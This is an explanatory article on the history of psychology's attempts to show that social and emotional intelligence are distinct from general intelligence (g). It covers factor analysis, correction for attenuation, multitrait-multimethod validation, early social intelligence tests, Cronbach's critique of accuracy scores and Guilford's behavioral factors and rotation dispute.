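# Psychology's attempts to separate social and emotional intelligence from general intelligence

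## What it takes to show that an ability is separate

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and deal with them well. Emotional intelligence, in its main version, is skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. Psychologists have tried to test for social intelligence since 1920 and for emotional intelligence since about 1990. Both efforts ran into trouble because people who do well on ordinary intelligence tests also tend to do well on questions about other people, so a high score on a social test may reflect little more than a high IQ.

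Anyone who proposes a new ability has to show that it differs from general intelligence, the broad ability that IQ tests estimate. If skill with people is separate, a school or employer that selects by IQ alone overlooks it. If it is mostly general intelligence applied to social material, the extra tests are redundant. There is now similar doubt about whether social skill is separate from general ability in AI systems, because the models that do best on social and cooperation benchmarks tend to do best on everything else too.

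Nearly all the evidence in the dispute over human abilities consists of correlations. Researchers disagree about how large the correlations should be, which tests to compare, and which corrections to make.

### Correlation, factors and g

A correlation, written *r*, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together across people. At 1, a person's score on one test can be worked out exactly from their score on the other, and at 0, one score doesn't help predict the other. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation.

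Nearly all correlations between scores on mental tests are positive, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe how the psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century data sets, some of them from researchers who had denied that any general ability existed, and found the positive pattern in all of them. The pattern also appears far from the usual university samples. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports on 217 Ecuadorian adults who took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. However, *g versus c*, a 2021 comparison of individual and group intelligence, points to low, zero and even negative correlations in many published tables.

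Charles Spearman gave this pattern its first systematic treatment in 1904. At a preparatory school, he collected the boys' rankings in Classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and tested how finely they could tell two tones apart. Every pair of measures correlated. The strongest correlation was between Classics and French (0.83), and the weakest was between music and pitch discrimination (0.40). Music correlated more strongly with Classics (0.63). Spearman concluded that different abilities correlate because each draws, to a different degree, on one common function. He named it General Intelligence, and psychologists now write it *g*. His samples were very small (the pitch figures came from 22 boys who took music lessons), but later and much larger studies confirmed the general pattern.

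The method that grew out of this work is factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores by a smaller number of underlying dimensions, or factors. A factor loading is the correlation between a test and a factor. An invented example with four tests:

| | Vocabulary | Number series | Block patterns | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
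| Block patterns | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |
| **Loading on *g*** | **0.8** | **0.7** | **0.6** | **0.5** |

The six correlations here follow from four loadings. If the tests share only one factor, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for vocabulary and number series. The calculation also works in reverse, so an analyst can use observed correlations to work out the loadings on a factor that can't be observed. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with two other tests, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives the square of vocabulary's loading: (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Real correlations never fit this neatly, so the software looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing them.

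A squared loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of people's scores) that the factor accounts for. That share is 64 per cent for vocabulary and 25 per cent for digit memory, and it averages a little over 43 per cent across the four tests. The average is similar in real test batteries. Deary and colleagues report that the general factor accounted for around 40 per cent of people's differences in performance in Carroll's data.

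Now add two new tests to the invented battery, one that asks people to name the emotion in a photographed face and one that asks what a person in a short film wants. Suppose each loads 0.6 on *g*. If *g* were all they had in common, they would correlate at 0.36. Suppose they in fact correlate at 0.60. The surplus of 0.24 needs another explanation, and a natural candidate is a second, narrower factor that covers skill at reading people. Verbal ability, memory and processing speed owe their recognised places beneath *g* to surpluses of just this kind, in a hierarchy whose best-known version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. (With more than one factor the analyst must also decide how to orient them, a step called rotation, and different choices can give different pictures.)

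None of this settles what *g* is. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that positive correlations could arise with no general ability at all. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) explains his idea that any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and that this overlap alone makes their scores correlate. Deary and colleagues say the cause of the correlations is still a mystery. The size of *g* also depends on which tests are in the battery. In *Overemphasized “g”*, Stankov (2017) puts it at about 35 per cent of the variance in the usual collections of reasoning and knowledge tests, but at an average of 23.8 per cent in five studies that added sensory tasks. So a researcher doesn't need a theory of *g* to ask whether a social test differs from it, but the answer will depend somewhat on which tests are used to measure *g*.

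### Unreliable tests look separate

People's scores on a test vary from one sitting to the next because they guess, sleep badly and misread questions. Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores, and psychologists estimate it by correlating two equivalent versions of the test or two halves of it. Random error in either of two tests pulls the correlation between them towards zero, so an unreliable test of social intelligence will correlate weakly with IQ even if social and general intelligence are closely related.

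Spearman also supplied the remedy, known as the correction for attenuation:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose a new social test correlates at 0.54 with an IQ test, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.85 respectively. Dividing 0.54 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, about 0.825, corrects for measurement error and gives a correlation of about 0.65. The shared variance rises from 29 to about 43 per cent, which still leaves plenty of room for a distinct ability. But if the social test's reliability were only 0.40, the same observed correlation would correct to about 0.93, leaving almost no room for one.

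Spearman checked the formula with a shooting experiment. He had a man shoot at numbered bands on a target in a set order, and then had a woman shoot at the same series. Each shot was in effect an error-prone measurement of the number aimed at. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at 0.52. The man's successive attempts correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. The correction gives 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or 1.00, which is the correct value because both had aimed at the same bands.

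The statistician Karl Pearson objected that Spearman's formula could produce correlations above 1, which are impossible, as Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*. Spearman's own 1904 results included a 1.01 and a 1.04. He attributed such values to sampling error and said they should count as 1. A more serious limit is that the formula assumes the errors in the two tests are unrelated. People who are ill on the day of testing will do badly on both tests, which raises the correlation between them, and the correction then magnifies an agreement that was partly accidental.

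A correlation corrected for measurement error bears on whether two abilities are the same. The correction does not improve a test's predictive power, a caution that Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky, so an employer using a test has only the uncorrected correlation to work with.

### Three demands on a new ability

Researchers who disagree about much else roughly agree on the criteria a proposed ability must meet. Stankov asks that its measures be reliable, that they correlate with each other well enough to define a factor, and that they correlate moderately with intelligence. In *Emotional intelligence meets traditional standards for an intelligence*, a 1999 defence of emotional intelligence, Mayer, Caruso and Peter Salovey ask for abilities that form a related set, overlap with known intelligences and still show some unique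 variance. They add that an intelligence should develop with age and experience. In the terms most of the literature uses, these criteria amount to convergent and discriminant validity, and critics of new tests usually add incremental validity.

Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same ability agree. If a test with photographs of faces and a test with written stories both measure the understanding of emotion, people who do well on one should do well on the other. Plausible ideas can fail this requirement. Stankov's example is rationality, which some psychologists regard as distinct from intelligence and measure by people's susceptibility to cognitive biases such as overconfidence. The separate bias measures were reliable enough, but they correlated at an average of 0.06 with one another and 0.17 with standard measures of intelligence. There was little sign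 of one general ability behind them.

Discriminant validity is the degree to which a measure is distinct from measures of other things. For tests of social and emotional intelligence, the most obvious comparison is with *g*, followed closely by personality. Researchers can only show that a test differs from the particular measures they compare it with, so a test that is distinct from IQ may still turn out to measure personality.

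Another criterion is incremental validity, the improvement in predicting an outcome, such as grades or job performance, when a test is added to other measures. This check is necessary because almost any test with a decent *g* loading will predict school results. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (2018) cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen's finding that the parts of a standard IQ battery with the highest *g* loadings were generally also the best predictors of grades and class rank. A social test that loads 0.6 on *g* would predict grades even if its social content contributed nothing, so it has to be judged by how much it improves on the predictions of an IQ test alone.

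### How a shared method imitates a shared ability

The surplus correlation of 0.24 between the two invented face and film tests might exist because both were multiple-choice tests on a screen, which some people are better at, and not because of a social ability. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a procedure for dealing with this problem. It treats every test as a "trait-method unit", whose score reflects both the trait the tester cares about and the way of measuring it. Method variance is the part of the similarity between scores that comes from a common format, such as self-report or multiple choice. Because a single method can't separate this from the trait, Campbell and Fiske ask for at least two traits, each measured in at least two ways, with all the correlations in one table.

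Campbell and Fiske reprint a small multitrait-multimethod matrix of real data from a 1956 study of 166 people by G. D. Mayo. Mayo had peer ratings and an objective measure for each of two traits, intelligence and effort. Reliabilities, where known, are in brackets.

| | Intelligence (peers) | Effort (peers) | Intelligence (objective) | Effort (objective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (peers) | (0.85) | | | |
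| Effort (peers) | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Intelligence (objective) | **0.46** | 0.29 | – | |
| Effort (objective) | 0.46 | **0.40** | 0.10 | – |

The bold figures are the convergent ones, where the trait is the same and the method differs. Campbell and Fiske want them to be well above zero, and 0.46 and 0.40 are. They also want each to exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, and here the table gives way. The objective measure of effort correlates with peers' ratings of intelligence at 0.46, which is higher than its correlation with peers' ratings of effort. Ideally the bold figures would beat the correlations between different traits measured the same way as well, and the 0.66 between the two peer ratings is larger than either. (Their remaining requirement, that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, needs more than two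 traits to be of much use.)

Intelligence and effort correlate at 0.66 when peers rate both and at 0.10 when the measures are objective. Most of that gap probably comes from the halo effect, in which raters who think well of a person rate that person higher on everything. A researcher who had only the ratings could correct the 0.66 for unreliability, get 0.78, and conclude that intelligent people and hard workers are largely the same people.

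A 1934 study of schoolchildren, also in Campbell and Fiske's collection, is an even cruder example. Classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at between 0.63 and 0.78. A factor analysis of those ratings would have produced a strong general factor of good character. But the researchers had also measured the same four traits with a word-association test, and the two measures of any given trait correlated at no more than 0.16. The correlations among the ratings therefore came mostly from the rating method, not from the traits.

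In most of the tables that Campbell and Fiske gathered, the method of measurement accounted for more of the variation in scores than the traits did. One of their examples of a test that failed because it overlapped too much with another was an early test of social intelligence. They noted that when two measures meant for the same trait disagree, both may be bad, or only one, or there may be no single trait to measure.

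Method variance can distort the results of social and emotional tests in two opposite ways. If the new tests share a format with each other, their scores will correlate more than they should, and the tests will seem to measure a separate ability. If they share a format with the IQ test, such as written questions that require a lot of reading, they will correlate with IQ more than they should, and a real separate ability may be mistaken for *g*. Using several formats guards against both errors, but only as far as the formats really differ. Two self-report questionnaires with different titles, for example, still use the same method.

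### How much overlap with g is too much

A proposed ability can correlate moderately with *g* and still be separate. Vocabulary, memory and spatial skill all correlate with *g*, and psychologists still accept them as distinct abilities. A correlation near 1 after correction for measurement error does count against a separate ability, as does finding that the new measures have nothing in common once *g* is removed. Researchers have not agreed on a cutoff between a moderate correlation and one that is too high. A corrected correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the reliable variance unexplained by *g*. This leaves room for a separate ability but does not establish one, because the remaining variance could reflect the testing method, personality, or skill at one particular test.

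A correlation of zero would be a problem for another reason. Mental tests correlate positively so regularly that a task unrelated to any of them probably doesn't measure a mental ability in the usual sense. It might measure noise, or a taste or temperament such as warmth, which varies between people and has consequences but can't be right or wrong. This is why both Stankov and the defenders of emotional intelligence ask for some overlap with existing intelligence as well as some distance from it.

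The argument is partly circular, as Stankov's own complaint shows. Researchers chose the tasks that define intelligence partly because performance on them was correlated, and they dropped most of the sensory tasks early on. A skill that correlated only weakly with the chosen tasks would not count as intelligence, however useful it was. A zero correlation is therefore a good reason not to call a social skill "intelligence", but a much weaker reason to think the skill unreal or unimportant.

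## The first social intelligence tests, 1920–1960

In a 1920 article for *Harper's Magazine*, the psychologist Edward L. Thorndike divided intelligence into abstract intelligence (skill with ideas and symbols), mechanical intelligence (skill with objects such as tools and engines) and social intelligence (skill with people). He defined social intelligence as "the ability to understand and manage men and women ...", together with wise conduct towards other people. According to Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, most researchers still start from this definition. It combines understanding people with managing them, though a person may be able to do one without the other. Of the other definitions Weis and Süß collect, only one, from 1933, includes both.

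Thorndike claimed less for social intelligence than its later reputation suggests. He gave no data on it in his 1920 article and doubted that a laboratory test could capture it. He wrote that people showed it in nurseries, on playgrounds, and in barracks, factories and salesrooms. A proper test, he thought, would need real people to respond to, with their faces, voices and gestures, and time to adapt to them. His son Robert, also a psychologist, later described the 1920 proposal as a suggestion that there "might be three main types of intelligence". The proposal sorted tasks into types but left open whether people who are good at one type are also good at the others.

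### The George Washington test

Fred Moss, a psychology professor at George Washington University, built a written test. Historians usually date it to 1926, but The Harvard Crimson (1925) reported that October that Moss had just given it to 1,200 George Washington students, after trying it in several thousand cases of police selection. He hoped to tell the faculty which students were good mixers and would get along in the world. Within two years he and his colleague Thelma Hunt had scores from 7,000 people, which they analysed in *Are You Socially Intelligent?*, a Scientific American article for the public. They defined social intelligence as "the ability to get along with others".

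The Harvard Crimson printed one of the test's questions, which described a Harvard graduate working as caretaker of a small playground. Students had to choose whether he was most likely a drunkard or drug addict, unusually fond of children, unable to adjust to a position of responsibility, or a moron. The newspaper didn't give the official answer. Students had no caretaker to observe or talk to, so they had to know what jobs Americans in 1925 expected Harvard men to hold and then work out the most likely reason for an exception. Weis and Süß similarly argue that scores on the test as a whole depended less on socially intelligent behaviour than on knowing the customs of a particular social milieu.

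The later, shorter form had five subtests:

| Subtest | What test-takers did |
|---|---|
| Judgment in social situations | Chose a solution to a described social problem |
| Memory for names and faces | Studied photographs, then picked them out of a larger set |
| Observation of human behaviour | Marked statements about how people behave as true or false |
| Recognition of the mental states behind words | Read a remark and chose which of four emotions or states of mind it expressed |
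| Sense of humour | Chose the best ending for a joke |

Early editions also had a subtest on reading emotions from photographed faces and another on social information. Moss and his colleagues later dropped both and added the jokes, so the test included even less of the face, voice and gesture that Thorndike had thought essential.

To show that the scores mattered outside the test, Hunt reported in 1928 that they correlated with adults' occupational status, the number of extracurricular activities college students took part in, and supervisors' ratings of how well employees got along with people. But people with high IQs also tend to have higher-status jobs, and supervisors' ratings are open to the halo effect. The correlations alone can't show incremental validity over an IQ test. Later researchers did little to fill this gap. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*,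 found only a handful of studies, from any period, that checked whether social intelligence tests relate to socially competent behaviour.

### What the correlations showed

Hunt also compared the social test with the George Washington University Mental Alertness Test, an early IQ test, and found a correlation of 0.54, the same as in the earlier worked example. That is high for a test of something supposedly different, but it leaves plenty of room for a distinct ability if both tests are reasonably reliable.

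Nobody could show that the remaining variance had anything to do with social skill. Other studies found correlations of up to 0.70 between the George Washington test and measures of verbal intelligence, while Weis and Süß report no evidence that it agreed with other indicators of social intelligence. Kang and colleagues list studies from 1927 onwards with similar results, in which social intelligence measures, typically paper-and-pencil ones, correlated highly with academic intelligence and only weakly with one another. The tests therefore lacked both discriminant and convergent validity. Their overlap with academic intelligence could be explained if social skill depends on general intelligence, but their weak correlations with one another are harder to explain.

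Robert Thorndike, by then also at George Washington University, factor-analysed the test in 1936. Chan (1968) recounts in *Cognitive Behavioural Products of the Structure of Intellect Model* that Thorndike analysed the social subtests together with five verbal tests and concluded that a verbal factor would account for most of the variance in the social ones. The comparison was narrow, since it could show only how far the social subtests overlapped with verbal ability. But a social factor could still have appeared if the social subtests had shared extra variance, as the invented face and film tests did.

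The following year Thorndike and Saul Stein reviewed the attempts so far to measure social intelligence. They concluded that the George Washington test drew so heavily on the ability to work with words and ideas that "differences in social intelligence tend to be swamped by differences in abstract intelligence". On this view, differences in social intelligence may well exist, but nobody could see them in the test's scores.

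Herbert Woodrow's 1939 analysis was much broader, combining the five George Washington subtests with 47 other tests, including tests of attention, musical ability and spatial skill and parts of a general intelligence test. He extracted ten factors. The social subtests defined none of them and loaded on factors that verbal or memory tests defined. With so many different tests in the battery, a lack of variety in the comparison could not explain this result. The five subtests could still have measured five unrelated social skills, each too narrow to produce a factor, but that would not support a single social intelligence either.

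### Why questions about people become reading tests

The skills each subtest required help explain Woodrow's result. To choose the state of mind behind a remark, a test-taker has to understand the remark and know the difference between words such as "scorn" and "envy". True-or-false statements about human behaviour favour people who have read and remembered a good deal. Finding the best ending to a joke requires verbal inference. The exception is the subtest on names and faces, which tests memory.

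Written questions remove much of the work that a real social situation requires. At a party, someone has to notice that a guest has gone quiet, decide that it matters, guess why, and think of something to say, all while the conversation moves on. A test item states the relevant facts in order, leaves out the irrelevant ones, and supplies four possible responses, so answering it becomes a short exercise in reading comprehension.

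Weis and Süß explain the overlap with a 1996 argument by Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer that a social task resembles an academic one when its material contradicts people's expectations, when the material is novel, or when the task is highly structured. Written items tend to have all three features. The items are novel because few people have met awkward social situations as a paragraph of text, though everyone has met them in life. Weis and Süß suggest that working out a situation in that form takes much the same mental work as an academic test.

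Verbal tests may also measure social thinking. Spearman argued in 1927 that thinking about what other people think and feel means working out "psychological relations", and that highly abstract verbal tests such as analogies also involve these relations. If he was right, some of the correlation between social and verbal tests comes from social thinking in the verbal tests. An ordinary correlation can't distinguish this from the effect of verbal ability on the social tests. The obvious remedy was to test social understanding without words.

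### Wedeck's pictures and Wechsler's objection

Spearman thought that pictures could measure this ability well. In his results, tasks on psychological relations correlated with one another more than *g* could explain, and he concluded that there was a special ability "broad enough to merit being tested". This conclusion was notable because he had proposed *g* and had for years resisted the idea of abilities narrower than *g* but broader than the skill required by a single test.

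J. Wedeck followed this up in a 1947 study, which is the best early evidence for a separate ability. He made eight tests to look for an "ability to judge correctly the feelings, moods, motivations of individuals" that was distinct from verbal ability. Four used paintings by well-known contemporary artists and a fifth used photographs of popular film actors, with problems about the social situations in the pictures. He analysed the eight tests along with four verbal tests and three that used figures. He found *g*, a verbal factor, and a third factor that he called psychological and labelled with the Greek letter psi. Chan credits him with the first report of a factor for understanding other people's behaviour.

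The design addressed the criticism of the George Washington test fairly directly, because the battery included verbal tests that allowed verbal skill to appear as a separate factor. The three figure tests also made it harder to mistake general skill with visual material for the psychological factor, although pictures of people have little in common with abstract designs, and the psychological tests may all have shared a format that the figure tests didn't. Wedeck's result also didn't show whether high scorers got along better with other people.

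Ronald Taft also objected to the pictures themselves. In 1955 he complained that they show stereotyped emotions, whereas researchers studying social intelligence should care about the distinctive way a particular person shows a feeling. Older research on faces gives his objection some support. Antoinette Feleky photographed her own posed expressions in 1914 and found that people readily recognised some and confused others. Investigators in the 1920s disagreed about whether the upper or lower part of the face gave better clues. A test-maker who decides that an actor's face shows contempt is relying on a convention, so the score may partly reflect the test-taker's knowledge of that convention.

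David Wechsler, whose intelligence scales became the standard IQ tests for adults, rejected the idea of a separate ability. In 1958 he wrote that "social intelligence is just general intelligence applied to social situations". His own scale had a subtest called Picture Arrangement, in which people arranged shuffled cartoon panels into a story. He counted it as a measure of general intelligence, although he accepted that it drew on the ability to size up a social situation. His position fits the George Washington results well. It also explains everyday social failures without a second ability, because a clever person may handle people badly out of shyness, impatience or lack of interest. If he was right, *g* and the verbal factor should have accounted for everything social in Wedeck's tests, but they left some of it unexplained. That was one study with one kind of material. The evidence for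 Wechsler's view is also limited, because a correlation of 0.54 is too low to show that the social test and the IQ test measured the same thing.

### Cronbach and the accuracy of judgments

Other researchers studied how accurately people could judge a real person rather than a fictional one. Usually, two people each filled in a personality questionnaire about themselves, and then one of them, the judge, filled it in again as the other person would. The closer the predictions were to the other person's actual answers, the better the judge's "empathy" or "social sensitivity". Rosalind Dymond used this method to build a scale of empathic ability in 1949. The method was attractive because the right answers came from the person being judged, not from the test author's opinion.

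The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach took the score apart in a 1954 technical report for the US Office of Naval Research, an early version of his better-known 1955 paper. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, measured a judge's error by taking the difference between prediction and answer on each question, squaring it, and adding up the squares. He then showed that this total mixes several unrelated things. An invented case with two people, two questions and a seven-point scale makes the difficulty plain:

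| | Ann, sociable | Ann, anxious | Ben, sociable | Ben, anxious | Error per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | – |
| First judge | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Second judge | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The two judges get the same score, even though the first knows only what people are like on average and gave identical answers for Ann and Ben. The second judge saw exactly how Ann and Ben differ, and lost marks only for rating everything one point too high.

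Cronbach divided the error into four components:

- **Elevation**: how far the judge's average prediction is from the average of everyone's actual answers.
- **Differential elevation**: how well the judge knows which people tend to give higher answers overall.
- **Stereotype accuracy**: how well the judge knows which questions get higher answers from people in general.
- **Differential accuracy**: how well the judge knows who is high or low on a particular question, once the other three are out of the way.

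The second judge's error is all elevation, a squared gap of 1 on each of two questions, for a total of 2. The first judge's error is all differential accuracy. Most people would say that the second judge is the one who understands others, but a researcher with only the total couldn't tell the two judges apart.

Published findings were hard to interpret because judges' accuracy scores depended partly on how they used the response scale. In a study by Chowdhry and Newcomb, group members estimated what percentage of their group would agree with various statements, and leaders' estimates were more accurate. Cronbach pointed out that the leaders may only have used the right part of the percentage scale. Lorge and Diamond showed that this could happen in an experiment where judges estimated how many people would pass each item on an ability test. The worst judges' estimates correlated at 0.56 with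 the truth, and the best judges' at 0.73. When the experimenters told them the difficulty of a few items, the worst rose to 0.73 and the best only to 0.77, so most of the gap had come from the worst judges' lack of a reference point. Dymond had also reported that accurate judges were easy to judge. According to Cronbach, this could happen with no insight on either side, because a person who uses the scale in the typical way makes smaller errors about others and is easier for others to predict.

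He also worked out how a judge could lower the error, and the answer is awkward for anyone who wants to treat the score as a measure of perceptiveness. For any one component, the error depends on the spread of the judge's predictions (*s*), the true spread (*t*) and the correlation between predictions and truth (*r*):

error = *s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*

This is smallest when *s* = *rt*. Suppose a teacher's guesses at pupils' IQs correlate at 0.5 with their real IQs, and the real scores have a standard deviation of 16. The teacher's guesses should then be less spread out, with a standard deviation of 8. A judge who can't tell people apart at all does best by predicting the same score for everyone. Similarly, Nathaniel Gage had found that judges predicted a stranger better when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual. A judge could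 therefore score well by guessing cautiously and relying on an accurate stereotype.

Several investigators had also found these scores very unreliable, so a low correlation between "empathy" and IQ would have been weak evidence that the two were separate. Cronbach concluded that the scores mixed several components and that the results could not be interpreted, but he did not conclude that nobody can read other people. He identified the components that researchers would have to measure separately, including differential accuracy, which is close to what most people mean by understanding someone. But researchers mostly took his analysis as a reason to leave the subject. According to the psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan, who was in the audience, the industrial psychologist Frank Landy said in a 2005 lecture on the history of social intelligence that Cronbach's critiques had all but ended the study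 of person perception by 1960.

Landy is harsher about the tests. In *'That Woman'*, a short piece about the lecture, he calls the research from 1920 to the early 1960s "a largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with the George Washington test, which psychologists were still giving at the end of that period. By then, he writes, Robert Thorndike, Cronbach and Wechsler had all dismissed social intelligence. J. P. Guilford, who had studied facial expressions in the 1920s, had not dismissed it, and his group at the University of Southern California started again with tests that used as few words as possible.

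## Guilford's tests and the rotation dispute, 1958–1999

J. P. Guilford doubted that *g* existed at all. During the Second World War he had developed a large number of printed tests for classifying American airmen. In the 1950s he devised a scheme, the Structure of Intellect, to put the many separate abilities that researchers were extracting from such tests in order. It sorts any mental task in three ways:

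- **Operation** (what the person does with the information): cognition, which means recognising or understanding it; memory; divergent production, which means coming up with many different answers; convergent production, which means arriving at the one best answer; or evaluation.
- **Content** (the kind of information): figural, such as shapes; symbolic, such as letters and numbers; semantic, which covers the meanings of words and ideas; or behavioral, which covers people's feelings, moods and intentions.
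- **Product** (the form the result takes): a unit, class, relation, system, transformation or implication.

Guilford combined five operations, four contents and six products to define 120 separate abilities. Thirty of them (5 × 6) have behavioral content, so Guilford divided Thorndike's single social intelligence into 30 abilities. Later subdivisions raised the model's total from 120 to 180 by 1988, according to Butler's *A Confirmatory Factor Analysis of Selected Factors of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model* (1990).

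Tests were not always easy to classify. One test asks people to state what three numbers have in common. Guilford and Hoepfner (1966), in *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966*, list it under the cognition of symbolic classes, but Butler uses it as an example of the convergent production of symbolic units.

Guilford argued that a single genuine zero correlation between two intellectual tests would disprove *g* as a universal factor. Believers in *g* replied that his kind of analysis made the general factor disappear. Chan describes the trial Guilford ran in response. He invented two sets of loadings that included a general factor and gave trainees only the correlations that followed from them. The trainees, who did not know what pattern they were supposed to find, recovered the general factor every time.

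### Tests with few words

The behavioral category began as a row of empty boxes. Guilford added it in 1958 on purely hypothetical grounds, Chan writes, to make room for what Thorndike had called social intelligence and Spearman had called psychological relations. Maureen O'Sullivan and Richard de Mille, working in Guilford's laboratory with money from the Office of Naval Research, set out to fill the six boxes for the cognition of behavioral information. They made 23 tests out of photographs, cartoons, drawings and recorded voices. These are some of them, as Guilford and Hoepfner describe them:

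| Product | Test | What test-takers did |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Faces | Chose the man's face that expressed the same feeling as a given woman's face |
| Classes | Expression Grouping | Chose the expression that belonged with a given group of expressions |
| Relations | Silhouette Relations | Looked at two people in silhouette and chose the photographed face that showed what one of them felt |
| Systems | Missing Cartoons | Chose the panel that completed a cartoon strip and made sense of the characters' thoughts and feelings |
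| Transformations | Picture Exchange | Chose the photograph that would change the meaning of a picture story if it replaced one of the originals |
| Implications | Cartoon Predictions | Chose the cartoon that showed what would happen next |

Social Translations was the only verbal test in the batteries the group later published. Test takers read a remark made between two people and chose another pair who would mean something different by it.

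The group's battery had two safeguards that the George Washington test lacked. Each of the six abilities had at least three tests with different kinds of material, so a factor was less likely to reflect a single format. Of the 47 tests in the full battery, 24 weren't social and served as markers for abilities that researchers already recognised. If the social tests merely measured one of those abilities, they should have loaded on its factor.

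O'Sullivan, Guilford and de Mille reported in 1965 that they had found six behavioral factors among eleventh-grade students, one for each product. Six is the correct number, though sources disagree because O'Sullivan, writing forty years later, remembered five. Guilford and Hoepfner's 1966 catalogue gives all six the codes reserved for demonstrated factors and marks a neighbouring cell in the table as still under investigation. Chan also listed six by name in 1968.

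Chan gave eighth graders near Montreal six of the tests, covering four of the six abilities. She found evidence of a behavioral dimension at that age too, though it was less distinct than among the older students. Her finding is useful support because she worked outside Guilford's laboratory and did not use his method of rotation, which soon became the main point of dispute.

According to Chan, the researchers avoided the word "social" because their tests covered the understanding of particular individuals, which is a different skill from knowing what the average person thinks. Cronbach had separated the two skills in his analysis of judges' errors. But *The Validity of Tests of Social Intelligence* (Hoepfner, 1973) describes the test material as stereotypic behaviour by individual people, so Taft's complaint that Wedeck's pictures showed conventional emotions applies to these tests too.

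### Creative social intelligence, and the end of the project

Choosing the right cartoon panel is weak evidence that a person can act usefully in a social situation. In *Measuring Creative Social Intelligence* (1969), Hendricks, Guilford and Hoepfner took up this second half of Thorndike's definition and studied how people cope with others. Guilford classified this ability as the divergent production of behavioral information, which again came in six forms. Weis and Süß's list of the six includes acting in ways that communicate a state of mind, keeping up a sequence of interactions with another person, and predicting many possible outcomes of a situation.

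The creative side of social intelligence was harder to test, since a multiple-choice answer doesn't show that someone can act. Hoepfner reports that the group developed four types of performance test that didn't use paper and pencil, but gave them to only 30 people. Weis and Süß thought these creative abilities were meaningful and found that almost nobody had pursued them. In 1993, Chen and Michael only reanalyzed the 1969 data.

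Work on the cognition tests also gradually stopped. This puzzled Landy, who had come to see the Guilford group's research as a possible turning point for the subject. Even Cronbach had accepted in 1970 that at least one of the behavioral factors was clearly unique. In his 2005 lecture, Landy wondered aloud why "that woman" had given up when the work was going well. O'Sullivan, who was in the audience, told him that she'd had a life to get on with.

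In a longer answer printed with Landy's account, she described the difficulties of the research. The computers filled buildings, and the programs handled only 30 variables at a time, while the battery had 47 tests. Videotaping was clumsy, and good photographic reproduction was very expensive. Psychologists in the 1970s were interested in tangible behaviour and paid little attention to hidden abilities. She also told Landy that being a junior researcher under a "legend" who met his assistants every other week was a challenge. The group published six of the 23 tests. None of these reasons concerned the results, and the strongest criticism of the results came in 1973, after the project had ended.

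### How one set of correlations gives many answers

The attack concerned rotation, the choice of how to orient the factors. This choice arises only when there are at least two factors. With two, each test has two loadings, which work like coordinates on a map. The correlations determine only the tests' positions relative to one another, so the analyst can turn the axes to any angle without moving the tests.

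Suppose four tests have the correlations that follow from the two left-hand columns of this invented table:

| | Words | People | General | People versus words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.64 | −0.35 |
| Analogies | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| Faces | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Films | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other. With the words and people factors, the correlation between vocabulary and analogies is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.48. With the general factor and its companion, it is 0.64 × 0.64 + (−0.35) × (−0.21), which is also 0.48. Both pairs of factors give the same six correlations, apart from rounding.

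Yet in the left-hand columns, skill with people looks like a separate ability from skill with words. In the right-hand columns, one general ability seems to run through all four tests, and a lesser factor separates people who do relatively well on the social ones. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees turns the first description into the second. Every angle in between gives another solution with exactly the same correlations, so there are infinitely many, and no amount of extra data of the same kind can help us choose between them.

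Researchers therefore need a rule. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed simple structure, in which each test loads strongly on as few factors as possible and close to zero on the rest. That rule would favour the words and people columns. It reflects a preference for tidy descriptions, and someone who believes in *g* can reasonably reject it, but an analyst can apply it without knowing which theory the result is meant to support.

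Guilford's group at first rotated the axes by hand, using graphs, and kept them at right angles so that the factors stayed uncorrelated. Butler says it was hard to find factors this way that were both meaningful and replicable. In the 1960s the group switched to a method from Norman Cliff that rotates the factors towards a target chosen beforehand. Statisticians call this a Procrustes rotation, after the innkeeper of Greek myth who stretched or trimmed his guests to fit the bed. The analyst writes down the loadings that the theory predicts. The computer then finds the rotation that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the actual loadings and the target, according to the SAS software documentation page *Simplicity Functions for Rotations*.

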